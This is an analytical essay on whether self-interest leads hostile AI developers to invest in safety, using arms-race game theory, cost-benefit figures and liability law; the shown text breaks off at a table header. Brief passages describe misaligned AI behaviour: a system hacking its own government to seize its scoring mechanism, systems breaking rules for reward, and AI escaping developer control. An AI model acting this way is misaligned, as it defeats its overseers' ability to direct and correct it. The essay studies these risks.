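# Would a hostile AI developer still invest in safety? Self-interest and loss of control in an arms race

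## Why would a developer that is hostile to its rivals care about AI safety?

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Among states, analysts most often discuss the race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would go further and be far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet racing to reach superintelligence, but they warn that if a race takes hold, a rival may pull ahead or the competition may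 end in war, as in earlier arms races. They also warn of a new risk, that the builders may lose control of the system itself.

An AI system that its developer can't control could harm the country or company that built it, so even a developer that wishes its rivals ill has a selfish motive to be careful. The developer here is whichever company or state decides how fast and how carefully to build the system. People disagree about how much care this motive would produce, partly because "AI safety" covers some dangers that a selfish developer has good reason to prevent and others that it could ignore without hurting itself.

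### Loss of control, alignment and control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop or correct it. If a chatbot insults a customer against its developer's wishes, the developer has not lost control of it, because engineers can still retrain it or switch it off.

Published definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how much has to go wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also defines it from the developer's side, as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. *International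 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It also describes a slower process, passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions. This can happen even if no system disobeys, so it falls outside the definition used above.

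Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developer intends. This is harder than giving an order, because companies shape a system's behaviour by training it, and training can instil a goal that only resembles the intended one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A system can be aligned in this sense whether or not its developer's intentions are good. For example, a system that faithfully carries out a government's plan of attack is aligned with that government.

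In AI safety, control means measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is not aligned. A developer might restrict the system's access to the internet, monitor what it does, or require a person to approve important actions. According to Uuk and colleagues, a system that robustly pursues its developer's objectives will remain controllable, but an unaligned one may still be containable if the safeguards are strong enough. Alignment and control both require safety investment, which is the money, computing power or staff that a developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of losing control.

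### The argument from self-interest

An AI system that its developer cannot steer does not serve the developer, however capable it is. It can also do damage, and the people, computers and power stations closest to it are usually the developer's own. Even a developer that is hostile to its rivals and cares only about its own people and property therefore has a reason to pay for measures that make such damage less likely.

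The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) for readers worried about China and Russia. The paper argues bluntly that a misaligned AI could harm the government that uses it. A system told to break into enemy servers may break into its own government's instead, because that is the easiest way to seize the mechanism that scores its performance. A system set to design biological weapons may release a plague at home. The group compares such an AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad, and concludes that safety is part of national power and does not compete with it.

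The missile comparison is a little too strong. Nobody wants a missile that always explodes on the pad, but a government at war might accept one that does so one time in twenty. Developers are likely to face the second kind of choice, since they will seldom know in advance that a system is misaligned. The argument therefore gives a selfish developer a reason to reduce the odds of disaster, but it does not show that the developer will refuse to proceed until those odds are negligible.

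Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from their opponents' premises. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage over every other military. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the state that built it, because that state's forces would be no better able to resist. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would probably be decisive only if capabilities rose too fast for rivals to catch up, which would also leave little time to work out methods of control. They take no position on how probable loss of control is, and they assume that states put their own survival first, not that they are benevolent. A reader who doubts that AI will ever overpower an army can reject this version of the argument, but that doubt also undermines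 much of the case for racing.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing control of a system to suffering serious harm from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and notes that writers often imply that one leads to the other without making clear how. A runaway program might only waste electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to do real damage a system would need the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The developer has considerable influence over the setting. If it connects a system to its own power grid or cloud computing centres, it gives the system access that could let it harm the developer. The system would not need hostile intent. According to Rendall and colleagues,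 the main worry is a system whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources that they need.

A developer must also believe that loss of control is a real danger before self-interest will lead it to invest in safety, and the evidence leaves room for doubt. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. Their evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the investigations of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Yet they expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

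### Which dangers the argument covers

Some of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on the developer or on people whose welfare it cares about, such as a government's citizens or a company's shareholders. This is the developer's own loss. The rest, which would fall on everyone else, is external harm. A selfish developer weighs only its own loss against the cost of precautions.

The argument from self-interest works best for accidental loss of control, because the accident can harm the developer itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost", one that threatens both the developer and its rival. Even then, a selfish calculation would undercount the harm. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a disaster killed everyone, a government that counted only American lives would ignore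 about 96% of the deaths.

Deliberately using an AI system against an enemy involves no loss of control. If a government orders a system to cripple another country's hospitals and the system does so, it is working as intended. A developer that ignores or even welcomes the victims' suffering has no selfish reason to prevent this, unless the harm could come back to it, as when an engineered disease crosses the border or the victim retaliates. Its spending on alignment may even make things worse for the enemy, since a weapon that follows orders is more useful to an attacker. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might strike first to stop a superintelligence project before it is finished, which would give the developer a selfish reason to avoid threatening others. But the developer could respond to that risk by hiding its project instead of making it safer.

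AI can also harm outsiders who are neither the developer's enemies nor its own people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI that helps someone create sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, while the company that built the system may suffer none. Economists call this a market failure because the company's costs don't reflect all the harm its product does to society. The incentive to prevent such harm is weakest when the damage is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Courts can strengthen that incentive by making the company pay for the damage, though according to their report it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI. Losing customers can have the same effect. Without liability, lost customers or some similar pressure, a rational, self-interested company can ignore the damage.

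### What changes when there is a rival

Safety precautions slow a developer down, and researchers often call the lost progress the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) points out that following safety requirements is both more expensive and slower than ignoring them. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) presents this tradeoff as a choice between a more capable version of a technology and a less capable one that its builders understand better. A developer with no competitors might accept the delay as an inconvenience, but the delay may decide who wins if a rival is close behind.

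Two couriers can stand in for the developers. Each morning a shop pays €100 to whichever courier arrives first. If both drive carefully or both drive fast, each wins half the time. If only one drives fast, that one always wins. A courier who drives fast has a one-in-ten chance of scraping a parked car, which damages both vehicles but doesn't delay the van. The courier pays for the damage to the van (own loss). The car's owner never finds out who was responsible, so the owner pays for the damage to the car (external harm). The speed cost of careful driving is the reduced chance of arriving first.

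A player's best response is the choice that serves the player best, given what the others do. Suppose repairing the van costs €200, so that fast driving costs €20 on average. Against a careful rival, a courier earns an average of €50 by driving carefully and €80 by driving fast. Against a fast rival, a courier earns nothing by driving carefully and an average of €30 by driving fast. Driving fast is the best response in both cases. When both couriers drive fast, neither can gain by slowing down alone, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Each earns an average of €30, although both would have earned €50 if both had driven carefully. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

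If the repair instead costs €800, or €80 on average, driving fast earns €20 against a careful rival, while driving carefully earns €50. Against a fast rival, driving fast loses €30, while driving carefully loses nothing. Both couriers therefore drive carefully, even if they detest each other. Neither calculation includes the damage to the parked car, so they would make the same choice whether that damage was ten euros or ten thousand.

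AI differs from this example in two important ways. A scrape harms only the courier who caused it, whereas a loss of control over AI could ruin every competitor, no matter which one caused it. The couriers also care only about their own earnings, while a hostile state dislikes its rival's success for its own sake, which researchers measure as enmity.

### Two opposing claims

Some writers think that self-interest makes even hostile rivals careful. Katzke and Futerman argue that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing and will race only if they believe others will. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's interest if the state considers loss of control bad enough. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, defends a similar view and credits the researcher Katja Grace with making the point for years.

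Others argue that a race makes developers careless even when they know the danger. Roussel and colleagues trace the first formal version of this claim to Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who described competitors skimping on safety to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition over AGI creates incentives that "systematically undermine safety". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that the drive for dominance could lead to decisions that unintentionally endanger all of humanity, and adds that developers tend to see their own actions as good. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI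 researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, even between governments that took the safety risk seriously.

Some researchers draw on both views. The title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, reflects the pessimistic view, but Roussel and colleagues credit the report with combining both views in one model. Rendall and colleagues believe that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race, but that a race, once under way, would loosen restraints. These beliefs are compatible because a state can want to avoid a race and still cut corners once it is in one.

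The main disagreement is over a developer that understands the danger but expects a less careful rival to win if it slows down. If disaster would be far worse for the developer than defeat, it has reason to slow down anyway. If defeat looks almost as bad, or if the rival seems certain to take the risk regardless, its own caution may appear to achieve very little. Despite their confidence in restraint, Katzke and Futerman concede that a state may judge that removing a threat to humanity would expose it to a more likely threat to its own survival.

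## How much safety would self-interest buy if there were no rival?

A rival's effect is easier to judge if we know how careful the same developer would be alone. How much a lone developer would invest in safety depends on how effective each precaution is and how much of the harm from a disaster the developer itself would suffer.

### Where a selfish developer stops spending

Suppose the chance of a disastrous loss of control is p0 if the developer takes no precautions, and that investing x billion dollars in safety lowers it to p0·exp(−kx), where k measures how effective the spending is. If k is 0.01, each further billion removes about 1% of the remaining risk, so the risk halves with every $69 billion. Let L be the developer's own loss in a disaster, also in billions of dollars.

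When the risk is p, spending another billion dollars lowers it by about k·p and saves the developer k·p·L in expected losses. The developer keeps spending while the saving exceeds the cost and stops when k·p·L = 1. The remaining risk is then 1/(kL), and the total spending needed to reach it is x = ln(k·p0·L)/k. If k·p0·L is below 1, even the first billion costs more than it saves, so the developer spends nothing.

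The table shows the results for an initial risk of 10% and a k of 0.01, both chosen only for illustration. The company counts only its own market value. Both states value each life at $13 million, but one counts only its 340 million citizens, roughly the population of the United States, while the other counts everyone.

| What the developer counts | Own loss | Safety investment | Remaining risk |
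|---|---|---|---|
| A company's market value | $1.75 trillion | $56 billion | 5.7% |
| 340 million citizens | $4,420 trillion | $840 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| 8.2 billion people | $107,000 trillion | $1,160 billion | 1 in 1.07 million |

The selfish state spends almost three-quarters of what it would spend if it counted foreigners as well as its own people. The missing $320 billion would have made the disaster 24 times less likely. If the disaster killed everyone, the selfish state's remaining risk would amount to about 185,000 expected deaths worldwide, against fewer than 8,000 if it had counted foreigners. The company has so much less to lose that it stops spending when the risk is still about 2,500 times the selfish state's.

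The $13 million is close to the "value of a statistical life" that American agencies use, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using that figure would raise the selfish state's spending by only $9 billion.

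Multiplying such a figure by a whole population is questionable. The result, $4,420 trillion, is more than 140 times what the United States produces in a year, so no one could ever pay it. People's willingness to pay for tiny reductions in risk may also be a poor guide to how they value the survival of their country. But even a large error in the estimated loss would change the spending figure relatively little. If the true loss were a tenth as big, the state would spend $230 billion less, although it would also accept ten times the risk.

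### What depends on the shape of the curve

Two of these results do not depend on the exponential curve. Whenever each additional dollar buys less safety than the last, a developer with more to lose will spend at least as much as one with less, and a developer with too little to lose will spend nothing. The amounts they spend depend more on the curve's exact shape.

Suppose instead that risk falls to p0/(1 + kx). The first billion dollars reduces risk as much as before, but later billions reduce it much less. The selfish state now spends about $6.5 trillion and stops at a risk of 0.15%. If it counted harm to the whole world, it would spend about $33 trillion and stop at 0.03%. Ignoring foreigners makes the disaster only five times as likely in this case, but taking them into account would cost an extra $26 trillion, compared with $320 billion under the exponential curve.

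Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove at any price. If half of the initial 10% is of this kind, both states end up just above 5%. Whether they count foreigners hardly matters, because almost none of the remaining risk can be removed. The company spends nothing on safety, since with only five percentage points left to remove, its first billion would no longer pay for itself.

The company's caution also depends on how effective precautions are. If each billion removed 0.5% of the remaining risk instead of 1%, the company would again spend nothing, while the selfish state would nearly double its budget to about $1,540 billion. When precautions are less effective, a developer with an enormous loss at stake has reason to buy more of them, but one with a modest loss may stop buying.

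### What economists would have a country spend

Two studies replace the invented numbers with estimates, and both conclude that a country has selfish reasons to spend far more than it does. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider spending less than $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They judge that this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

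Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the country pays at once and benefits only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package pays for itself even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if the reduction is 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and the assumptions about discounting and the value of life are less severe.

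The weak point is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley consider this a low bar, since the measures would need to avert a catastrophe in only one of every thousand plausible versions of the coming decade. That is a judgement, and it covers the whole package, of which AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion. Their work is better evidence that a selfish government should care about catastrophes in general than that it should spend any particular sum on AI.

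They also show the limits of self-interest. On their cautious assumptions, a United States that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would not pay $1 trillion by itself to lower the risk by the same 0.1 points, though a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI by itself. He imagines an average American who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of human extinction ten years from now. The risk falls exponentially with spending, as in the example above, but only down to a floor. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's national output would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million.

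On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The person stops there partly because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Jones then adds some concern for a future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value at stake. Spending rises to 29.5% of GDP, but the risk falls only to 0.56%, because it cannot go below a floor of 0.5%. Unselfish motives therefore raise spending a lot but improve safety only a little, the reverse of the example with no floor.

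Since no one knows the right assumptions, Jones ran the calculation ten million times with randomly drawn values. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the danger is very small or money does little to reduce it. The developer in the example likewise spends nothing when k·p0·L is below 1. In Jones's main case, the corresponding product is about 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall to 0.3, and a rational country would spend nothing.

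One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones's main case therefore implies spending about $4.9 trillion a year, far more than the one-off $840 billion in the table. The gap is mostly due to different assumptions about how effective the spending is. In the table, $69 billion halves the risk, while in the main case it takes about $31 trillion to halve only the removable part. Neither figure is based on measurement. The argument that a selfish country should spend heavily is fairly strong, but nobody knows how much safety the money would buy.

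Jones assumes that AI will be built and asks how much to spend on making it safe. A country might also ask whether to build it at all. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who value each doubling of income as much as the last would accept a 33% chance of extinction. People who value each doubling less than the last would accept 2% or less. But even they would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates, because it would reduce their risk of dying from other causes. A selfish population might therefore spend generously on precautions and still build AI at a risk of extinction that outsiders would find appalling.

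### Companies that cannot pay for the damage

A country's people bear their own losses in a disaster, but a company can lose no more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects the company's incentives. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage will pay only $30,000, and so treats the accident like one that causes $30,000 of damage. Shavell also considers an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build a plant that is not worth the risk to society, and then spend too little on making it safe.

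In Shavell's model, a party that must pay for any damage it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and takes more care as its assets grow. The company in the table behaves the same way. If it were worth less than $1 trillion, it would spend nothing on safety. It is worth $1.75 trillion, so it spends $56 billion, and it would spend the same whether the disaster cost outsiders $2 trillion or $2,000 trillion.

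Even a disaster far short of extinction could pass that limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* says that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt an AI company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At the Department of Transportation's value per life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, eight times what the company is worth. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The threat of lawsuits can therefore make a company more careful about accidents it could survive, but it adds little reason to prevent larger ones.

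The legal rule can change this somewhat. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires, so meeting the standard removes all of its liability. Shavell shows that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the company in the table would lose its $1.75 trillion only through court damages. Under strict liability, it spends $56 billion on safety and faces another $100 billion in expected damages, for a total of $156 billion. Under a negligence rule, it would meet any standard that cost less than that total. A standard costing just under $156 billion would nearly triple its safety spending and bring the risk down to about 2%. But if the court required the $840 billion that the selfish state would spend, the company would save money by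 being negligent.

Insurance could make a company pay in advance for the danger it creates, but a company that can escape part of its liability through bankruptcy has little reason to insure that part. If it had assets of $30,000 and faced possible damages of $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would cover losses it would never have borne. Shavell (2005) later examined laws that require a party to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance encourages care if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and set the premium accordingly. If they cannot, it may make the company less careful, because someone else will pay for the accident. Insurers would find it much harder to judge whether an AI company has aligned its system than to check whether a nuclear plant has installed a valve.

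A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever damages one of them could not pay. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' precautions. This would raise the limit on the damages that could be paid, but all the companies together are still worth far less than the people they could harm.

### Leaders and the people they govern

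So far the calculations have treated a country as one person with one interest, but a handful of officials set the budget. Selfishness alone would not make these officials spend less on safety than the public would want. A president might care about nobody else, value their own life at $13 million and pay an average share of tax. Each billion dollars of safety spending would cost this president about $3 and lower their chance of dying by as much as anyone else's. The best budget for the president would be $840 billion, the same as for the 340 million citizens together.

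A leader's interests diverge from the population's when the leader faces losses or hopes for gains that the population does not share. A short term of office can cause this, because precautions must be paid for immediately while a disaster may happen under a successor. If a president counts only a quarter of the loss because the rest would probably fall after the next election, the best budget drops to about $700 billion and the remaining risk is four times as high. The exponential curve makes this effect look mild. If the risk were harder to reduce, a short horizon could eliminate the incentive, as a low market value did for the company.

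A leader may also have more to fear from waiting than humanity as a whole does. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the dangers people face until it exists, assuming that a successful launch would end those dangers. Waiting makes sense as long as it reduces the launch risk each year by more than the yearly chance of dying in the meantime. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder observes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. Someone who faces a 1% yearly chance of personal ruin would launch at a risk of about 9%. By the same arithmetic, a ruler with a 10% yearly chance of losing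 power, who cared about nothing else and expected superintelligence to make that power secure, would launch at a risk of 50%.

Old age has a similar effect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the launch of superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine that extends this to 1,400 years. A launch with a chance q of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if (1 − q) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any q below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

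Few people would have to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety improves. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m1 the much lower chance afterwards, and r the rate at which the launch risk declines. Launching when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) maximizes expected lifespan. Someone who expects to live another 40 years has an m0 of 1/40. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would want to wait about nine years, until it reached 19%. Someone with ten years left has an m0 of 1/10 and would want to wait only four months, accepting a risk of 48%.

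An ageing leader could therefore gain from a launch that a young citizen would rightly fear. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates than the comfortable and secure, and mentions glory, profit and influence as further reasons for haste. But people may not act on these interests. An old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, although Bostrom notes that the young also have parents they want to save. Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, says that AI may kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

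Bostrom's results also give an impatient leader a reason for some caution. Safety research probably advances fastest once engineers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He does not present the models as policy advice, since they leave out future generations and assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date.

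### Would leaders not die too?

One reply to these worries is that leaders have lives, families and offices to lose too, and often live more comfortably than the people they govern. Someone who already has great power also has less to gain from a gamble. The example of the selfish president shows that this reply is sound when the disaster would kill everyone and the leader expects no special reward, because the leader's fear of death then protects the whole country.

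Self-interest gives less protection from a smaller disaster. If a loss of control shut down hospitals and killed 10,000 people, the head of government would almost certainly survive and might keep the job. Fear of death also doesn't guarantee caution from a leader who expects to die or fall from power soon anyway, which is the situation that Binder's and Bostrom's models describe.

Company executives may bear a much larger share of the cost of safety than presidents do. Suppose the chief executive of the $1.75 trillion company owns 2% of it, worth $35 billion, and values their own life at the same amount. A disaster would then cost them twice as much as losing the shares alone. They would want the company to act as if its own loss were $3.5 trillion and to spend $125 billion on safety instead of $56 billion. The remaining risk would fall by half, to just under 3%, which is still more than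 a thousand times what the selfish state would accept. Some executives might want to spend less than this, since Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk.

### Why the most optimistic developer tends to go first

A developer's safety spending depends on how large it believes the risk is. Jones cites a survey in which more than 2,500 AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The company in the table spends $56 billion if it believes the initial risk is 10%, and nothing if it believes the risk is 5%. The selfish state's spending is less sensitive to its estimate, but if it thinks the initial risk is 1% when it is really 10%, it spends about $610 billion instead of $840 billion and leaves ten times as much risk as it intended.

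Errors of this kind do not cancel out when several developers can launch a dangerous system. Suppose there are five developers, the true risk is 10%, and each will launch only if it believes the risk is below 5%. Each estimates the risk independently and has a one-in-five chance of putting it below 5%. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one will launch, even though each would probably judge correctly. With ten developers, the chance of a launch is 89%.

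Other things being equal, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Shulman and Thornley, who credit the point to Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describe it as a form of winner's curse, like an auction won by the bidder who most overestimates the prize. It can happen even if the developers are not enemies and don't want to beat each other. Competition adds a separate pressure.

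The example probably overstates the problem, because real developers read the same research and hear about the same accidents, so they will often be right or wrong together. Waiting for others to agree would help much more. If the five developers launched only when at least three of them considered the risk acceptable, the chance of a launch would fall from 67% to about 6%. But a developer that trusts its own estimate will see the others' doubts as a mistake, and a purely selfish one has no reason to accept a delay it believes is pointless.

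## How does hostility to a rival change the safety a developer chooses?

A developer may underestimate the danger of AI even if it doesn't care who builds it first. But the more a hostile developer dreads its enemy's success, the more risk of disaster it may accept to prevent that success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this tradeoff. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and other researchers have since extended the model.

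### A race in which precautions cost speed

Several teams, such as companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c represents its talent, money and equipment, and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

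For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 that chooses a safety of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety of 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a rival's safe victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

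Enmity here is a team's loss if its rival wins divided by its loss in a disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning safely. A company that would go bankrupt in either case has an enmity of 1, even if its managers have no ill will toward the competitor. A government that hates its rival has an enmity of 0.1 if it considers a disaster ten times the loss of a rival victory.

The other number that matters is µ, which measures how important capability is compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution scores the same as the worst possible team taking none. When µ is 10, precautions seldom affect who wins. Armstrong and colleagues think that µ depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where a team gains little by taking risks.

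### When no team knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all n teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n.

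Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ. Finishing ahead of a rival is worth s to the team instead of (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the cut gains it ε·es/µ on average. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so it costs the team ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

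es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

With two teams and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(2e), where e is the enmity between them. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers safety from 1, where there is no risk of disaster, to 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

Teams that consider a rival's victory no better than a disaster therefore still take half of the available precautions. Their motive is selfish, because a disaster would destroy their own prize. A team that took no precautions would be more likely to finish first but certain to cause a disaster if it did. The temptation to skip precautions also weakens as safety falls. If both teams are careless, a rival's victory will probably end in disaster anyway, so each team has less reason to prevent it.

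The result is still bad for both teams. At an enmity of 1, each wins half the time and succeeds in half of its victories, for an average payoff of 0.25. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time but earn an average of 0.5. Like the couriers facing the €200 repair, neither team can secure the better result alone.

### Enemies who would prefer a disaster

At an enmity above 1, a team would rather see a disaster than its rival's triumph, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it aside. Extending their formula to such teams, again with two teams and a µ of 1, gives a safety of 0.25 at an enmity of 2 and 0.125 at an enmity of 4, which means a 75% and 87.5% risk of disaster. Doubling the enmity halves the safety, but no finite enmity reduces it to zero, because each team still wants its own system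 to work if it wins.

Hatred this strong can also remove the teams' reason to agree on more safety. Before the race, each of two teams has an even chance of winning, so a race in which both choose a safety of s is worth s(1 − e/2) to each. As long as e is below 2, this value rises with s, and both teams would gain from a treaty that required complete precautions. Above 2, the value falls as s rises. At an enmity of 4, each team expects −0.125 from the reckless race and −1 from a perfectly safe one, because it dreads its rival's success more than it values its own. Each would take a few precautions for its own sake but refuse a treaty that required both to take more.

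Such preferences are hard to attribute to a whole country, since the disaster would ruin its own people too. They are easier to imagine in a leader who expects to be executed after a defeat.

Developers have more room to bargain when enmity is below 1, and they may be able to lower it further. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. Bova and colleagues examine a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes. This leaves developers with less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

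Suppose the winner gives away half of its prize, and every firm values a dollar spent on the chosen causes as much as 60 cents of its own profit. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, an enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625. If two firms know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 49%. But the researchers acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. That problem would be worse between hostile states, which have no shared court.

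### What the teams know about each other

A developer usually knows something about its own abilities. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', its safety in equilibrium is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win and so have more to lose from a disaster. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.45, and one with a capability of 0.1 chooses 0.05. The stronger team always wins. When µ is 1, its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk of disaster is two-thirds.

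If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the nearest laggard. Suppose the leader chooses a safety of s. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard stops challenging when the two are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader chooses this level, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as e.

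A leader is reckless when a rival is close behind, but a large lead lets it be careful. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions. It never launches its system, but its willingness to launch forces the leader to hurry.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 1. The rows for enmities of 2 and 4 extend the model beyond the range that Armstrong and colleagues considered.

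| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
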